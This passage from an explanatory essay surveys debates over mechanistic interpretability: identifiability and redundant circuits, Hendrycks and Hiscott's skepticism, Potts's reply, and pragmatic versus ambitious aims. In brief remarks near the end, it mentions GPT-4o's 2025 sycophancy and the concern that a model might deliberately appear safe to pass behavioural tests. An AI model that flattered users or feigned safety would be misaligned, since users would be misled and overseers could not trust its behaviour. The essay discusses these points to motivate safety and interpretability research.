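Better prompts and better averages would not help if several different explanations fitted all the evidence. For example, a network could detect whether exactly one of two switches is on by checking that at least one is on and that they are not both on. It could also check separately for "first on, second off" and "first off, second on". A network with spare capacity might contain units for both methods, and either set would reproduce the behaviour by itself. A researcher who found one set would have a faithful circuit and a clear explanation, with no sign that the other set existed.

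Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that this problem lies behind many of the field's unreliable results. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Interpretability has a similar embarrassment, since SAEs find plausible features in random networks. But Méloux and colleagues think the field's underlying problem is more serious than a missing statistical correction.

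They describe it with a concept from statistics called identifiability. Let $\theta$ stand for an explanation and $P_\theta$ for the observations it predicts. Explanations are identifiable if

$$\theta \neq \theta' \implies P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'},$$

that is, if any two different explanations predict different observations. The two methods for the switches fail this condition as long as the researcher looks only at the output. Interventions on the inside can separate them in principle, but redundant pathways make this difficult, because disabling one leaves the other in place. The backup heads in the IOI circuit are a real case.

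The strongest evidence comes from networks small enough for researchers to check every possibility. Méloux and colleagues cite a study of such networks, also led by Méloux, that found multiple incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. It found them both when researchers searched for a circuit first and then interpreted it, and when they started from a candidate procedure and looked for matching activations. MIB's two tracks roughly follow these approaches. Méloux and colleagues also cite a proof that existing methods that start from a candidate procedure can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks. This is a reason for caution about the success of trained directions in MIB, although the benchmark at least tests them on examples not used in training.

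Toy networks can't show how often the problem arises in large models. Two methods found circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, which is consistent with the problem but could equally mean that one or both methods are inaccurate. Some experiments rule out far more alternative explanations than others. When Prakash and colleagues copied a vector between two stories, few rival explanations would have predicted "beer" at the same layers, whereas many more are compatible with a circuit that merely preserves the right answer.

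Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its margin of uncertainty and comparing it with specific alternatives. The simplest comparison is to run the same analysis on a random network, which they call a very low bar. They give up the search for the one true algorithm and consider an explanation good if it helps people predict and control a system, including in conditions they haven't tested. By that standard, two explanations of the switches could both be acceptable if they agree wherever it matters.

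### Whether a short explanation can exist

Some critics think the search for mechanisms is misguided from the start. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare large models to the weather and the brain. Such systems have huge numbers of parts with weak and irregular connections, and scientists study them through large-scale patterns, as meteorologists study the weather without tracing individual molecules.

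They also argue that advanced models are too large to explain briefly. A model's parameters can fill a terabyte, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind fits in about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Shortening the explanation means leaving out unusual cases, which are where a model is most likely to do something dangerous.

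Modular addition supports the first half of this argument, since the formula that explains the network can replace the network. But the argument applies to a summary of everything a model can do. An explanation of one behaviour needs to cover only the parts of the model that matter for that behaviour, and it can run to many pages or take the form of software that a computer checks. Knowing the mechanism behind most cases of a behaviour would also be useful, even if the exceptions required separate study.

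Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to this pessimism by pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He adds that biologists have not given up, even though they study systems that are harder to observe and that nobody designed. Researchers can read every number in a model and repeat an experiment exactly, which no biologist can do with a brain. This makes experiments easier but doesn't guarantee simple results, since a computer simulation of the weather is also closed and deterministic, yet its behaviour is complex.

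Further research could narrow this factual disagreement. If fully explaining each new behaviour kept requiring thousands of neurons with no recognisable roles, Hendrycks and Hiscott would look right. The evidence so far is mixed, since even the small circuit Arora and colleagues found for choosing a verb form contains about 200 neurons.

### Whether the research has paid off

Hendrycks and Hiscott also review a series of methods that first caused excitement and then disappointed, and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Their examples include a neuron in a language model whose apparent meaning changed when researchers used a different dataset. They also cite the Chinchilla study, which took months and, they say, found components that worked less well after a slight change to the task. The components did work less well after the switch to random capital letters, but not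 after the changes to the layout.

The list extends beyond its target to include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a decision and which Barez and colleagues classify separately from mechanistic methods. It also omits attribution graphs. The essay opens by saying that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability in March 2025, but it later says the change concerned SAEs, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. That is a significant failure of one tool, and it agrees with the MIB results, but it doesn't show that every attempt to trace a computation fails.

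Potts judges the field more favourably. He credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers, and says that studies of how models encode word order helped those models handle much longer texts. However, his definition of interpretability covers any close analysis of how networks learn and behave, including informal experiments. Some of the successes he cites therefore don't answer a critic who objects specifically to reverse engineering, and the disagreement is partly about definitions.

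On AI safety, Potts largely agrees with the critics. His example is from 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for it. Potts writes that he still has no success story to cite, and he advises the field to study phenomena that people care about instead of toy problems.

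*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* makes the same complaint more cautiously. It finds the strongest evidence in well-defined cases such as induction heads and IOI, and says that most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks. The review gives no count and did not assess the quality of the studies it collected, so "most" is an informed impression. That impression fits more recent research, in which studies of commercial models cover more complex behaviour but usually rely on a limited set of prompts.

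### How much understanding is enough

Researchers also disagree about the purpose of the research, and agreeing on the evidence would not settle this. Barez and colleagues distinguish "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at measurable progress on tasks that stand in for safety problems, from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of the mechanism. A direction that corrects most of a web agent's invented actions is a success by the pragmatic standard but falls far short of the ambitious one, since nobody knows which components produce the direction.

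Hendrycks and Hiscott favour a pragmatic approach called representation engineering, which Hendrycks has helped develop. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack, and conclude that safety research can advance without explaining mechanisms. They add that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that the overall organisation matters more than any single part.

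The argument for going further is that attempts to control a model without understanding it can fail unnoticed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* warns that steering may suppress a problem's visible symptoms without changing the underlying computation. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that behavioural tests may not expose a model that deliberately appears safe. These arguments explain why a complete account of a model's computation would be valuable, but they don't show that anyone can produce one, or how much effort it deserves compared with work that may help sooner.

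Some researchers want to judge the field by what others can do with its results. Barez and colleagues cite several recent works, including Orgad and colleagues (2026), that call for higher scientific standards and more use of interpretability in model evaluation and other applications. Judged by usefulness, a monitor that detects harmful requests could succeed without a circuit explanation, even though an accurate circuit for IOI might not.

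Potts says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on large teams that try to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as models enter situations with higher stakes and more determined adversaries. Hendrycks and Hiscott would reduce the resources for mechanistic work and plan on the assumption that it will not succeed. Both sides accept that this work has contributed little to safety so far, so their plans differ mostly because of how likely they think a breakthrough is and how many resources they would commit to the chance of one.
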